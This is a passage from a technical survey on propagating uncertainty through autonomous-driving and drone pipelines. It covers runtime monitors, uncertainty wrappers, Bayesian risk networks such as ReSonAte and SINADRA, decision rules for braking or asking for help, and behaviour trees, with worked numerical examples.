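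The entropy adds no new information, because it depends only on p. S always rises with p, so both rank the paths' safety in the same order. The entropy only changes how much weight that ranking gets relative to the planner's other preferences. The network's own uncertainty enters earlier, when the averaging pulls p towards the middle.

On difficult NAVSIM scenes, the network scored 59.70 without the overhead map. Adding the map without uncertainty raised the score by 6.85 points to 66.55, and including uncertainty raised it by another 2.64 to 69.19. Adding uncertainty about road-edge points, as UncAD does, gave 59.02, slightly below the original 59.70.

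The comparison between 66.55 and 69.19 isolates the effect of uncertainty better than anything in the UncAD experiment. But both scores come from single plans among road users who do not react. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, one system led another by 3 points on a related NAVSIM score but did worse than it in closed loop.

#### A closed-loop result

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) tests an end-to-end system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network proposes 128 paths at each moment, and the differences between them indicate how uncertain it is. A simple safety rule based on this uncertainty raised the driving score by 1.7%. That gain is small given how much results in this type of test vary from run to run, as Wang and colleagues note.

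These experiments suggest that an end-to-end network can still benefit from an explicit estimate of its own uncertainty. They also show that much of the reported improvement can come from other parts added at the same time.

### A clean test

A clean test would change only the uncertainty that the receiving component gets. The same trained detector, forecaster and planner would drive the same routes under four conditions:

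| What the forecaster and planner receive | What the condition is for |
|---|---|
| Each object's own uncertainty | Measures the effect of passing it on |
| The most likely class and a fixed, typical position uncertainty | Shows how the system drives when uncertainty is withheld |
| Real uncertainty estimates, shuffled between objects | Separates useful information from general caution |
| The true objects, without any error | Shows how well the planner could drive with perfect perception |

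The shuffled condition matters because larger uncertainties can make a car drive more slowly everywhere. If shuffled estimates reduce collisions as much as the correct ones, the car has only become more cautious, and a lower speed limit might work as well. Each object should keep its shuffled estimate for the whole run, because values that change during the run could cause other problems.

The run with true objects shows how much a planner could gain from better information about objects. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested detectors in closed loop. When given the true objects, one planner succeeded in 89.7% of events and another in only 56.8%. Better information about objects can do little for the second planner, which failed in nearly half of events even with perfect information.

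The forecaster needs training on real detector output, sometimes with the uncertainty and sometimes without it. Otherwise, it would do worse in one condition simply because that input was unfamiliar. The team should also train it several times from different random starting points, to check that the result does not depend on a particular one.

A test of whether passing uncertainty on helps needs a baseline that differs only in not passing it on. *DriveMind* (2026) describes a system that keeps several interpretations of a scene and updates their weights as it drives. Its baseline uses the same model and controller but starts again from a single interpretation at each step, so it loses its memory of the scene as well as its uncertainty. A better baseline would keep updating all the interpretations and pass only the most likely one to the controller.

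The simulator has to render images from wherever the car has driven and feed them to the detector, so that slowing down or changing lanes affects the detector's uncertainty. A benchmark such as nuPlan cannot test this because it supplies a list of objects instead of rendered images. According to *LaWanle*, some newer benchmarks render such views from reconstructed recordings of real roads. The other road users in the simulation should also react to the car.

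*Not All Uncertainty Matters* proposes judging uncertainty by whether resolving it would change the plan, and many of the test scenes should meet this criterion. If only 5% do, raising the success rate in those scenes by 20 percentage points raises the overall average by just 1 point. The team should run the same comparison in fog, at night, in another city and with a retrained detector, without recalibrating anything, and report each result separately.

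Before the test, the team should decide how to count collisions, near misses, unnecessary stops and progress. It could also multiply the uncertainty estimates by factors above and below 1, as Shah and colleagues did. If the estimates are well calibrated and the planner uses them properly, the car should generally drive best with a factor close to 1.

Suppose the car collides in 4% of runs when its components don't pass uncertainty on and in 2% when they do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 1,140 independent runs for each condition. If collisions are ten times rarer in both conditions, it needs nearly 12,000 for each. Using the same routes and random events in both conditions can reduce the number of runs needed, because the team can compare results route by route. Repeated runs on one route are not independent, so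 the confidence interval should come from resampling whole routes.

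## Estimating risk while the system runs

Tests before release show how often a car collides on average, but during operation the software has to judge specific situations, such as an unclear figure at the roadside. Dynamic risk assessment estimates the probability and severity of harm in the current situation from what the system can observe. It usually relies on runtime monitors, functions that check during operation whether a stated property holds.

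### What monitors watch

A monitor can watch a component's input, its internal values, its output or the surroundings. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated car with three kinds of monitor for its camera images. One raises an alarm when the image has too few sharp edges, which indicates blur. Another raises an alarm when connected black pixels cover more than 15% of the image, which indicates a blocked lens. The third is a network trained to reproduce images of clear and rainy scenes. It reproduces unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that the image differs from the training data.

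*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents an open-source toolkit that monitors a network's internal values. The toolkit records which neurons are active for each training image and warns when a new image produces a pattern outside that record.

None of these monitors uses the component's uncertainty estimate for each input. Monitors that do use it compare it with a threshold that someone has to choose.

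### Setting the threshold

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a car that follows another closely. A learned component estimates the friction between the leading car's tyres and the road. If the estimate is too low, the software underestimates how hard the leading car can brake and leaves too small a gap. An estimate that is too high only makes the gap larger than necessary. The monitor therefore needs the probability that the estimate is too low, not a general measure of uncertainty.

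The threshold can be fixed or depend on the situation. At low speed, a collision does less harm, so the car could accept more uncertainty. Groß and colleagues point to a warning in ISO 26262 that a very detailed list of situations can inappropriately lower the required integrity level. A developer who divided driving into hundreds of situations might find each one too rare to need strict treatment.

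Setting a separate threshold for each uncertain input can cause needless alarms. Suppose the safe distance depends on four estimates, and the acceptable probability that any of them is dangerously wrong is 1%. Dividing this equally gives each estimate a threshold of 0.25%. If one estimate has a 0.4% probability of being dangerously wrong and the others have 0.1% each, the combined probability is at most 0.7%, but the monitor on the first estimate still raises an alarm. Groß and colleagues suggest propagating the uncertainties into the safe distance and applying one threshold there. The component that calculates the distance must then combine them correctly. In their simulation, only friction is uncertain, so it does not test this suggestion.

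### Why a threshold gives false verdicts

Arnez and colleagues compared the drone pipeline's uncertainty on 200 images with one visible gate, 200 with none and 200 with several. The ranges overlapped, so no threshold could separate the three groups without mistakes.

Suppose the reported standard deviation of a speed command averages 0.30 metres per second when a gate is visible and 0.40 when none is. In both cases, the reported value varies from image to image and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05.

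| Alarm above | False alarms with a gate visible | Missed cases with no gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.35 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.40 | 2% | 50% |

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. Only a better uncertainty estimate, or additional information, can reduce both.

A single threshold on predicted spread can fail when outputs have several peaks. With two gates in view, both the drone's predicted sideways speeds and their predicted spreads had two peaks. Suppose a spread near 0.1 is normal with one gate and a spread near 0.5 is normal with two, but a dirty lens produces 0.3. A threshold of 0.2 detects the dirty lens but also raises a false alarm whenever two gates are in view, while a threshold of 0.6 misses the dirty lens. The monitor needs two accepted ranges with a gap between them, and its designers must know in advance that the drone will see both one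 gate and two.

Summarising the command by its standard deviation also hides whether the predicted speeds cluster around distinct options or are widely spread. If half the speeds are near −1 metre per second and half are near +1, the standard deviation is about 1, and the drone has two good options. If the speeds are spread evenly between −1.7 and +1.7, the standard deviation is almost the same, but the drone may have no good option.

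### Uncertainty wrappers

The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany developed the uncertainty wrapper, which estimates the probability that a learned component's output has a specified fault, such as the wrong class for a traffic sign. The wrapper treats the component as a black box.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes two models inside the wrapper. A scope model estimates whether the car has left the conditions the component was built to handle, for example by comparing its GPS position with the borders of Germany. A quality model estimates how much conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens increase the probability of error. It is a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups by a series of questions about those conditions. Experts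 can read the tree and check whether its divisions make sense.

For each group, engineers count errors on calibration data and calculate an upper limit on the error probability at a chosen confidence level. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls this limit a dependable estimate. Suppose the group "heavy rain at dusk" contains 500 calibration images and the component gets 10 wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.4%, so the wrapper reports 3.4% for every image in the group. If the car also has a 1% probability of being outside the intended scope, where every output counts as wrong, the total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.966, or about 4.4%.

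The wrapper thus gives each input the uncertainty estimated from its group's failure rate. This estimate has a definite meaning that the next component can use, which is often not true of a raw confidence score. But every input in a group gets the same estimate. If the tree uses only weather and light, a person pushing a bicycle on a clear day gets the same estimate as a person walking, even if the detector has rarely processed images of people pushing bicycles. A small change, such as slightly more rain, can also move an image into another group and change its estimate sharply.

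The 2022 study cites Jöckel and Kläs, who compared wrappers with ensembles and found wrappers particularly useful in difficult conditions such as limited training data.

#### Combining estimates over time

A car normally has many images of the same sign, and combining them raises the question of how uncertain the combined answer is. Suppose three images give the same class, with error probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Groß and colleagues compare three simple rules:

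| Rule | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the three values | 0.006 | Assumes independent errors |
| Take the lowest | 0.10 | Tends to select estimates that are too optimistic |
| Take the highest | 0.30 | Discards the benefit of repeated observations |

If a branch covers the sign in all three images, the probability that all three outputs are wrong could be as high as 0.10, nearly 17 times the product of their individual error probabilities.

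Their alternative is to train a second quality model on the whole series. This model uses four features: the share of outputs that agree with the combined answer, the number of images so far, the number of different classes reported, and the total certainty of the outputs that agree. It learns from data how much evidence a repeated answer adds and needs no independence assumption.

The wrapper was tested on 1,307 series of German traffic-sign images, with rain, haze, dirt and other defects added according to weather records and real street locations. Most defects persisted throughout a series, as they would on the road. Combining images made the classifications more accurate, and the new features improved the uncertainty estimates. But the same generator produced the defects in both the calibration and test images, so the experiment does not show how the wrapper would perform if real rain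 looked different.

This method carries uncertainty from one moment to the next within a single component. An engineer could extend it across the interface between components by using the detector's uncertainty as an input to a wrapper around the forecaster. The wrapper would then estimate from data how often forecasts fail when detections are uncertain.

### From an alarm to a collision risk

When the monitor raises an alarm, the probability that the output is wrong still depends on how often the component makes mistakes and how often the monitor raises false alarms.

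Suppose 2% of a detector's outputs are wrong. A monitor flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 490 | 650 | 24.6% |
| No alarm | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 | 0.43% |
| All outputs | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2% |

The monitor flags only 5% of correct outputs, but correct outputs are so much more common than errors that about three quarters of its alarms are false. An alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of an error from 2% to 24.6%.

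If one error in ten leads to a collision, the collision risk is 2.5% after an alarm and 0.04% without one. The average over all outputs is still 0.2%, the same as before the monitor was added, because the monitor makes the system safer only if the system responds to the alarm.

This calculation is a very small Bayesian network, with variables for whether the output is wrong, whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether the car collides. Larger networks add variables for weather, speed, other monitors and other components.

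### The architecture that Arnez and colleagues proposed

After the drone experiment, Arnez and colleagues outlined an architecture with three parts. Monitoring functions check the sensors, the predictions of the learned components and relevant conditions in the environment. A Bayesian network combines the monitors' outputs with the components' own probability distributions. The third part then selects the system's behaviour.

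Experts draw the network's structure, starting from a fault tree if necessary, and engineers fill in its probabilities from system data. The network's outputs are critical events the experts have identified, such as hitting a gate. Multiplying the probability of each event by its severity gives the risk.

The network takes in uncertainty from both the perception and control components, so it could in principle distinguish a drone that cannot see a gate from one that sees two gates and has no clear choice between them. A monitor on perception alone might flag both cases or neither.

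Arnez and colleagues also want the network to accept uncertain evidence. An ordinary network takes definite observations, such as "alarm" or "no alarm", but a learned monitor may output a 70% probability that its alarm condition holds. Rounding this up to a definite alarm would discard uncertainty in the part of the system that is supposed to manage it.

There are at least two ways to interpret the 70%, and in the example above they give very different results:

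- It may be the monitor's final probability, after allowing for how rare alarms are. The probability of an error is then 0.7 × 24.6% + 0.3 × 0.43%, or 17.4%.
- It may express only the strength of the new evidence, as odds of 7 to 3. Alarms normally occur for 6.5% of outputs, and combining the two gives a 14% probability that the alarm condition holds. The probability of an error is then 3.8%.

Arnez and colleagues cite work that distinguishes these two kinds of evidence but do not specify which kind their components would send. An engineer building the architecture would have to specify the kind at every interface to the network.

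The 2022 paper proposes this architecture but leaves its implementation to future work. Later projects have built parts of it, but none of those described below feeds the uncertainty of every learned component into one network.

Computing time need not rule out estimating risk while the system runs. *Survey of Bayesian Networks Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports 2011 work by Schumann and others, who concluded that Bayesian networks for monitoring software health could run on board once they were converted into a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications.

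### Frameworks built around perception

Arnez and colleagues took inspiration partly from three earlier frameworks. They criticise two of these, by Henne and others (2019) and Asaadi and others (2020), for stopping at perception. They describe the third, by Trapp and others (2018), as a concept for monitoring perception uncertainty, like that of Henne and others. The aviation method of Asaadi and others uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents how variables change over time.

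According to the 2022 paper by Groß and colleagues, the proposal by Henne and others feeds uncertainties from different stages of the perception chain into a component that manages dependability. That component also receives the output of a simpler, verified perception path. Groß and colleagues criticise the proposal for not specifying which uncertainty information the stages deliver or how the component processes it. The proposal supports the narrow claim by Arnez and colleagues that earlier frameworks stopped at perception, but it also shows that at least one of them had considered several stages within perception.

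### SINADRA: the intentions of other road users

*SINADRA* (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment; Reich and Trapp, 2020) addresses a different source of uncertainty, which is what other road users will do. It estimates this with a Bayesian network that uses knowledge about the situation. For instance, a bus at a stop raises the estimated probability that somebody will step into the road, even before a sensor detects anyone moving. It would be safe to assume that somebody always will, but the car would then slow down at every bus.

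The uncertainty here concerns human behaviour, not whether perception has identified the bus correctly. The 2022 paper by Groß and colleagues suggests feeding perception uncertainty into the same network, so that the accident probability would reflect both kinds of uncertainty. If the detector were 70% sure of the bus, the network could weight its prediction for a bus at a stop by 0.7 and its prediction for no bus by 0.3.

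*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) connects SINADRA to a planner. SINADRA's network assigns a probability to each behaviour that a nearby road user might show, and the planner uses these probabilities to keep the chance of breaking a safety constraint below a chosen limit. If the car breaks a constraint anyway, an emergency braking assistant takes over. Uncertainty therefore passes from prediction to planning, although the input to the prediction may still be a definite list of objects.

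Fraunhofer IESE also reports applying causal Bayesian networks to mobile robots in a warehouse project with Hitachi. The aim is to replace fixed worst-case assumptions about workers' movements with knowledge of the current situation.

### ReSonAte: collisions per minute

ReSonAte starts from a bow-tie diagram, a common way to present a hazard. The diagram has threats on the left, the loss of control in the middle and consequences on the right. Barriers along the lines between them are measures that can stop a threat from becoming an accident.

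In the example by Hartsell and colleagues, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in the car's path. A navigation network, which chooses the car's path and speed from camera images, is the barrier against both. If it fails, the car approaches an obstacle too fast, and automatic emergency braking is the last barrier before a collision. In the current state s, the rates are:

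R(too fast | s) = R(pedestrian | s) × [1 − P(B₁ | s)] + R(vehicle | s) × [1 − P(B₂ | s)]

R(collision | s) = R(too fast | s) × [1 − P(B₃ | s)]

R is the number of events per minute, and P is the probability that a barrier works. B₁ and B₂ are the navigation network's responses to pedestrians and vehicles, and B₃ is emergency braking. The state s contains the weather, any known component failures and the outputs of the monitors.

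Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car meets one pedestrian and one slow vehicle per minute. The navigation network handles 90% of each, and emergency braking handles 80% of the rest. The collision rate is (0.1 + 0.1) × 0.2 = 0.04 per minute, so the probability of at least one collision in the next minute is 1 − e^(−0.04), or 3.9%. If a monitor detects blur, and the navigation network handles only 60% of each when images are blurred, the rate rises to 0.16 per minute and the probability to 14.8%.

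Seven variables affect the estimate for the navigation network: a blur verdict and a blockage verdict for each of three cameras, and the output of the monitor that detects unfamiliar images. Rain and radar failure affect emergency braking. No component passes on an uncertainty estimate for its own output. The framework uses the quality and familiarity of the images to predict how well the navigation network will work, much as an uncertainty wrapper would. Hartsell and colleagues assume the environment's state is known exactly and leave confidence bounds on the risk estimate to future work.

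#### What the 600 runs show

The framework was tested in about 600 runs in CARLA, using 46 scenes with different weather and camera faults. Estimated and observed collision rates rose together. Above one collision per minute, the framework tended to overestimate the rate.

They also compared it with a fixed estimate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average over all the runs. The changing estimate fitted the results better by 30.9 units of log-likelihood over 608 runs, which means it made the typical outcome about 5% more probable than the fixed estimate did. The gain is modest for a single run but convincing over the whole set, especially since the fixed estimate was calculated from the same results it was tested on.

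The experiment is easier than the real task in two ways. A car that collides almost once a minute quickly produces enough data to check its risk estimates, while a car fit for public roads does not. The same simulator also supplied the data for both setting the probabilities and checking them.

The risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but adding the monitors increased the processing time per cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds. Most of the increase came from the monitor that detects unfamiliar images. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3 metres in 217 milliseconds.

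Hartsell and colleagues also tried ReSonAte on a simulated underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. When one thruster lost efficiency, the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25, and it fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. The researchers had not yet compared those estimates with observed collisions.

### A causal model of the operational design domain

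*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, July 2025) combines monitoring of the operational design domain with uncertainty from a learned component. Its example is a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

The method starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. Engineers trace the events that could lead to it and the conditions that contribute to each event, including fog, darkness, rain and speed. They arrange the events in a fault tree, then convert the tree into a Bayesian network with one variable for each event. Experts fill in the initial probability tables, and simulation data can refine them later.

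Larger networks add evidence about the training data, the tests and the object detector's uncertainty, estimated by dropout sampling. During operation, the software enters the observed weather, road type and speed into the network and recalculates a confidence score. The network includes uncertainty from the object detector only and does not cover how an uncertain detection would affect path planning or emergency braking. The score measures confidence in the detector, not the probability of a collision.

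They connected the network to a simulated car in CARLA and displayed its confidence score as the weather changed. This shows that the software runs, but they do not report whether detections failed more often when the score was low.

An intermediate result shows why such a comparison matters. They used a decision tree to learn the limits of the ODD from simulation data. As printed, one rule places a car driving faster than 43.79 km/h outside the ODD under certain lighting conditions, while another places a car driving faster than 56.64 km/h in little or no rain inside it under the same lighting. A car driving at 60 km/h in little or no rain satisfies both rules. In heavier rain, the rules also accept that speed when visibility is at most 2,615 metres and reject it when visibility is better. A network built on these limits would calculate a precise confidence score from an incorrect description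 of safe conditions.

### A process that names propagation

The survey *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, which appeared a year before the drone paper, includes a general process for managing uncertainty. Four of the activities in this process take place while the system runs. One is called "Track uncertainty propagation", and the other three assess how uncertainty affects the system's goals, its plans and the execution of those plans.

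The activity consists of monitoring the sources of uncertainty and updating models of the system accordingly. This is narrower than the name, which suggests that the community had already recognised the problem that Arnez and colleagues raised. In the survey's example, a sensor measures interference in a wireless network, and the software updates its estimate of how many messages will be lost. The process does not specify how one learned component's uncertainty should change the next component's estimate, though an engineer could include such a calculation in the models.

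The table compares the frameworks. All of them could be said to handle "uncertainty", so the middle column gives the source of the uncertainty each one uses.

| Framework | Uncertainty that enters | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Trapp and others (2018) | Perception | A concept, as Arnez and colleagues describe it |
| Henne and others (2019) | Several stages of perception | A concept, as Arnez and colleagues describe it |
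| Asaadi and others (2020) | One perception component | Arnez and colleagues cite the method without test results |
| SINADRA | Behaviour of other road users | A later planner uses its probabilities |
| ReSonAte | Image quality and familiarity, weather, component failures | About 600 simulated runs, compared with observed collisions |
| *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* | Any source the engineers identify | A process derived from survey answers |
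| Arnez and colleagues | All learned components, with monitors | None for the architecture |
| Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance | Object detector and ODD conditions | A simulated demonstration without accuracy figures |

### Where the probabilities come from

Experts can estimate the numbers that all these networks need, engineers can get them by counting events in simulations or on the road, and a fault tree can provide simple rules for combining them. Each of these sources has weaknesses.

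Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulations to estimate how often the navigation network copes with a slow vehicle. The six yes-or-no verdicts alone have 64 combinations, which leaves fewer than five simulations for each on average. They therefore estimated the effect of each variable separately, using Laplace's rule of succession:

P(barrier works | condition) = 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2)

Here n is the number of simulations with that condition, and k is the number in which the barrier failed. If 9 out of 40 runs with a blurred left camera end in failure, the estimated probability that the barrier works is 1 − 10/42, or 76%. The rule never gives 0% or 100%, which is sensible with few data, but it limits how reliable a barrier can appear. After 300 runs without a failure, the estimated failure probability is 1/302, or 0.33%. Showing by this method that a barrier fails only once in a million encounters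 would take about a million simulations.

Combining the separate estimates requires an assumption about how the conditions interact. Hartsell and colleagues assume that they occur independently, both overall and in the cases where the barrier works. For two conditions, this leads to:

P(works | both) = P(works | first) × P(works | second) / P(works)

If the assumptions are only approximately true, the formula can produce probabilities above 100%. Suppose the barrier works in 80% of all cases, and in 95% of cases where either of two favourable conditions holds. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.95 / 0.80, or about 113%. An engineer who uses it should check for such values. Capping them at 100% would hide the error without correcting the assumptions that caused it.

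Risk is harder to estimate because accidents are rare. Hartsell and colleagues plan to sample dangerous combinations of conditions more often than they occur naturally. Engineers must then correct for this oversampling, or the network will overestimate how often barriers fail.

### What happens when the probabilities are wrong

A wrong probability affects the risk estimate most seriously when no monitor raises an alarm, because the car then carries on as normal. The table returns to the detector with 2% wrong outputs and changes one assumption at a time:

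| What is actually true | Collision risk after an alarm | Collision risk without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | 2.5% | 0.04% |
| 10% of outputs are wrong, as perhaps in fog | 6.4% | 0.23% |
| The monitor flags only 50% of wrong outputs | 1.7% | 0.11% |
| The monitor flags 20% of right outputs | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| Half of unflagged errors lead to a collision | 2.5% | 0.21% |

Suppose the car's collision risk must not exceed 0.1%. Under the original assumptions, the car can continue normally when there is no alarm. In three of the other four cases, the real risk exceeds this limit, but a network with the original numbers still calculates a risk of 0.04%.

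The last row is easy to overlook because the original calculation assumes that flagged and unflagged errors are equally dangerous. A monitor may detect blurred images of distant objects well but confident mistakes about a person directly ahead poorly. In that case, its 80% detection rate overstates how much danger it removes.

Adding monitors can make the estimate worse if they share a weakness. Suppose the car has two monitors with the same detection and false-alarm rates, and the network treats them as independent. When both raise an alarm, the network calculates an 84% probability of an error. If they always agree because both depend on the same image features, the correct probability is 24.6%, the same as with one monitor. When neither raises an alarm, the network's estimate is less than a quarter of the true risk.

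Learning from operation, which Hartsell and colleagues list as a future extension, can correct wrong numbers but can also introduce new errors. Suppose the car slows down after every alarm and thereby avoids nine out of ten collisions. The recorded collision rate after an alarm falls from 2.5% to 0.25%. A network that learns from these records without accounting for the car's response will estimate the risk at 0.25% even when the car doesn't slow down and the risk is 2.5%. The network therefore needs a variable for the car's response.

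Engineers can check most of these numbers without waiting for collisions, by measuring the detector's error rate and the monitor's detection rate on labelled images, separately for fog, night and other conditions. If the monitor flags 160 of 200 wrong outputs, its true detection rate is probably between about 74% and 86%, assuming the errors are independent. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk of a collision without an alarm is then between about 0.03% and 0.06%. Reporting this range instead of a single figure of 0.04% would include the assessor's uncertainty about the monitor in the risk estimate.

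## Choosing a response when uncertainty is high

A risk estimate makes a vehicle safer only if the vehicle responds to it. The usual responses differ in how long they take, how much they cost and which kinds of uncertainty they suit.

| Response | Suitable when | Unsuitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with wider margins | The doubt concerns an object's exact position and there is room to spare | The possibilities call for different plans |
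| Slow down | A longer look will probably settle the question | The object is already too close, or traffic is close behind |
| Gather more information | A particular observation would change the plan and can arrive in time | Every likely answer leads to the same plan |
| Switch to a simpler verified controller | The complex controller is the doubtful part | Both controllers rely on the same doubtful input |
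| Ask a remote operator | The vehicle can wait safely and a person could interpret the scene | The vehicle needs an answer within a second or two |
| Stop in a safe place | No other response keeps the risk acceptable | The only place to stop is a junction or a busy lane |

At 50 km/h a car covers 30 metres in about two seconds, too little time for a remote operator to help with a pedestrian at that distance. Operators mostly advise cars that have already stopped or slowed. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, told Senator Ed Markey it had not used remote driving to perform driving tasks.

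An operator's advice can also be wrong. According to Senator Markey's office, all the companies he questioned claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

### Weighing the risk against the cost of braking

Suppose a collision does 1,000 units of harm and braking does 1, which covers the delay, the discomfort and the small chance of being hit from behind. Braking removes 80% of the collision risk. If p is the risk without braking, braking prevents 0.8 × 1,000 × p, or 800p, units of expected harm. It is worthwhile when p is above 1/800, or 0.125%.

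With the detector and monitor from the earlier example, the collision risk was 2.46% after an alarm and 0.043% without one. Braking adds 1 unit of loss. It reduces the expected loss from a collision by about 20 units after an alarm but by only 0.34 without one, so the car should brake after an alarm and otherwise continue.

The same calculation can compare several responses by adding each one's own cost to the expected cost of the remaining collision risk. In this table, which also uses invented numbers, slowing gently costs 0.2 and removes 40% of the risk, and stopping at the roadside costs 20 and removes 99%.

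| Risk if the car continues | Continue | Slow gently | Brake | Stop at the roadside | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.043% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 20.0 | Continue |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 20.0 | Slow gently |
| 2.46% | 24.6 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 20.2 | Brake |
| 15% | 150 | 90.2 | 31.0 | 21.5 | Stop |

A miscalibrated risk estimate can reverse the choice. If 10% of the detector's outputs are wrong in fog, instead of the assumed 2%, the true risk without an alarm is 0.23%. Braking would save 1.8 units, but the software still calculates a saving of 0.34, so the car carries on. Overestimating the risk can make the car brake unnecessarily. If the true risk is 0.05% but the software estimates 0.2%, it calculates that braking will save 1.6 units when the actual saving is 0.4.

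The rule tolerates less error when the risk is close to the threshold. Without an alarm, the choice is wrong if the true risk is at least three times the estimate, whereas after an alarm the true risk would have to be about one-twentieth of the estimate. Developers should therefore check calibration most carefully near 0.125%, where alarms are rare and most driving happens.

The choice also depends on the loss assigned to each outcome, which somebody has to justify. If a collision counts as a loss of 10,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.0125% and the car brakes with or without an alarm.

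### Whether resolving the uncertainty would change the plan

A car may be able to look again or request help before it brakes or continues. Suppose an instant check could reveal whether the detector's output is wrong, and one error in ten leads to a collision, as before. The car would brake only when the output is wrong. The value of the check is the expected loss from the best choice without it, minus the expected loss with it.

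| Probability that the output is wrong | Best choice without the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | Continue | 0.34 |
| 1.25% | Brake or continue | 0.99 |
| 24.6% | Brake | 0.75 |
| 50% | Brake | 0.50 |

Uncertainty matters to a decision if resolving it would change the plan. The check is most useful at a probability of 1.25%, where braking and continuing are equally good. The output is most uncertain at 50%, but the car should brake at that probability even without the check, so the check can only save it some unnecessary braking.

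*Not All Uncertainty Matters* applies this idea to a car that can ask a large vision-language model in the cloud for help. The model recognises more kinds of object than the car's own detector, but each request takes time and computing power. The method works in four steps:

1. The car's detector flags objects with a confidence score below a threshold as possibly unknown.
2. The software samples plausible positions for the uncertain objects and runs the motion planner on each version of the scene. It compares the planning cost with that of a cautious scene in which every object has a wide safety margin. The average relative saving is the expected planning gain.
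3. It subtracts the cost and delay of a request. The car asks for help only if the remaining gain exceeds a threshold and the answer should arrive before the car reaches the first obstacle that matters.
4. The cloud returns a suggested path. The car's own planner still controls the car, and ignores the suggestion if it is late or infeasible.

Suppose the planning cost is 50 in the cautious scene and 50, 50, 30 and 30 in four sampled scenes. The savings are 0%, 0%, 40% and 40%, so the expected gain is 20%. If the planning cost is 50 in all four sampled scenes, the expected gain is zero, however uncertain the detector's output is.

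The researchers tested the method in CARLA, the driving simulator, against a car that never asked for help and one that asked at fixed intervals. The first row averages 10 runs and the next three are based on 30 runs each. The table gives times to finish the route:

| Test | Never asks | Fixed intervals | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obstacles, four of them unknown | 25.94 s | 24.09 s | 22.35 s |
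| Slower driving, no unknown objects | 42.47 s | 42.31 s | 43.00 s |
| Slower driving, one unknown object | 48.05 s | 44.02 s | 44.86 s |
| Slower driving, two unknown objects | 55.36 s | 47.60 s | 45.44 s |
| Crossroads with a slow unknown vehicle | Always failed | 23.40 s | 17.28 s |

In the first test, the method made two requests and the fixed schedule made four. At the crossroads, the car was following the slow vehicle when a request led it to overtake. In the slower tests, the method's success rate was close to 100%. With two unknown objects, it was more than 6% above the next best, but that is a difference of about two runs out of 30, which could be chance.

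These results show that well-timed requests help, but they don't isolate the effect of decision relevance. The comparison didn't include a car that asked for help whenever its detector was unsure, so a simple confidence threshold might have done as well. The first step also misses some unknown objects, since the detector gave low confidence to only 61% of the unknown objects in test images.

The gain formula has two further weaknesses. The sampled scenes vary the positions of objects, while the cloud mainly helps identify them. The formula also lets improvements and losses cancel out. If one scene allows a plan 30% better than the cautious one and another requires a plan 30% worse, the average gain is zero, although knowing which scene is real would change the plan. The second case should be uncommon because the cautious scene has wide margins, but when it occurs, the car is in more danger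 than the cautious scene implies. A true value-of-information calculation would avoid the cancellation by testing the cautious plan itself in each sampled scene.

### Behaviour trees

Once engineers have decided which response suits which situation, the software needs a way to select one. A behaviour tree is a diagram of conditions and actions that gives each response a priority. The software runs through the tree from the top many times a second, and each node succeeds, fails or is still running. Two kinds of node direct the search:

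- A sequence node runs its branches in order and moves on only when the current one succeeds.
- A fallback node tries its branches in order until one of them succeeds or is still running.

Arnez and colleagues propose behaviour trees as the last part of their architecture, with a dedicated behaviour that searches for a gate when the drone cannot see one. They did not build the tree, but a simple version could have a fallback node at the top and three branches:

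1. If the collision risk is above the limit, stop and hover.
2. If no gate is in view, turn slowly to look for one.
3. Fly towards the gate.

Each of the first two branches is a sequence of one condition and one action. Suppose the risk is low and no gate is in view. The condition in branch 1 fails, so the software tries branch 2, whose condition succeeds, and the drone starts to turn. On the next pass, the software starts again at branch 1. If the risk has since risen, the drone stops and hovers, even though the search is unfinished. *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (2022) describes this repeated check of every task as what lets a tree respond to changes in the surroundings.

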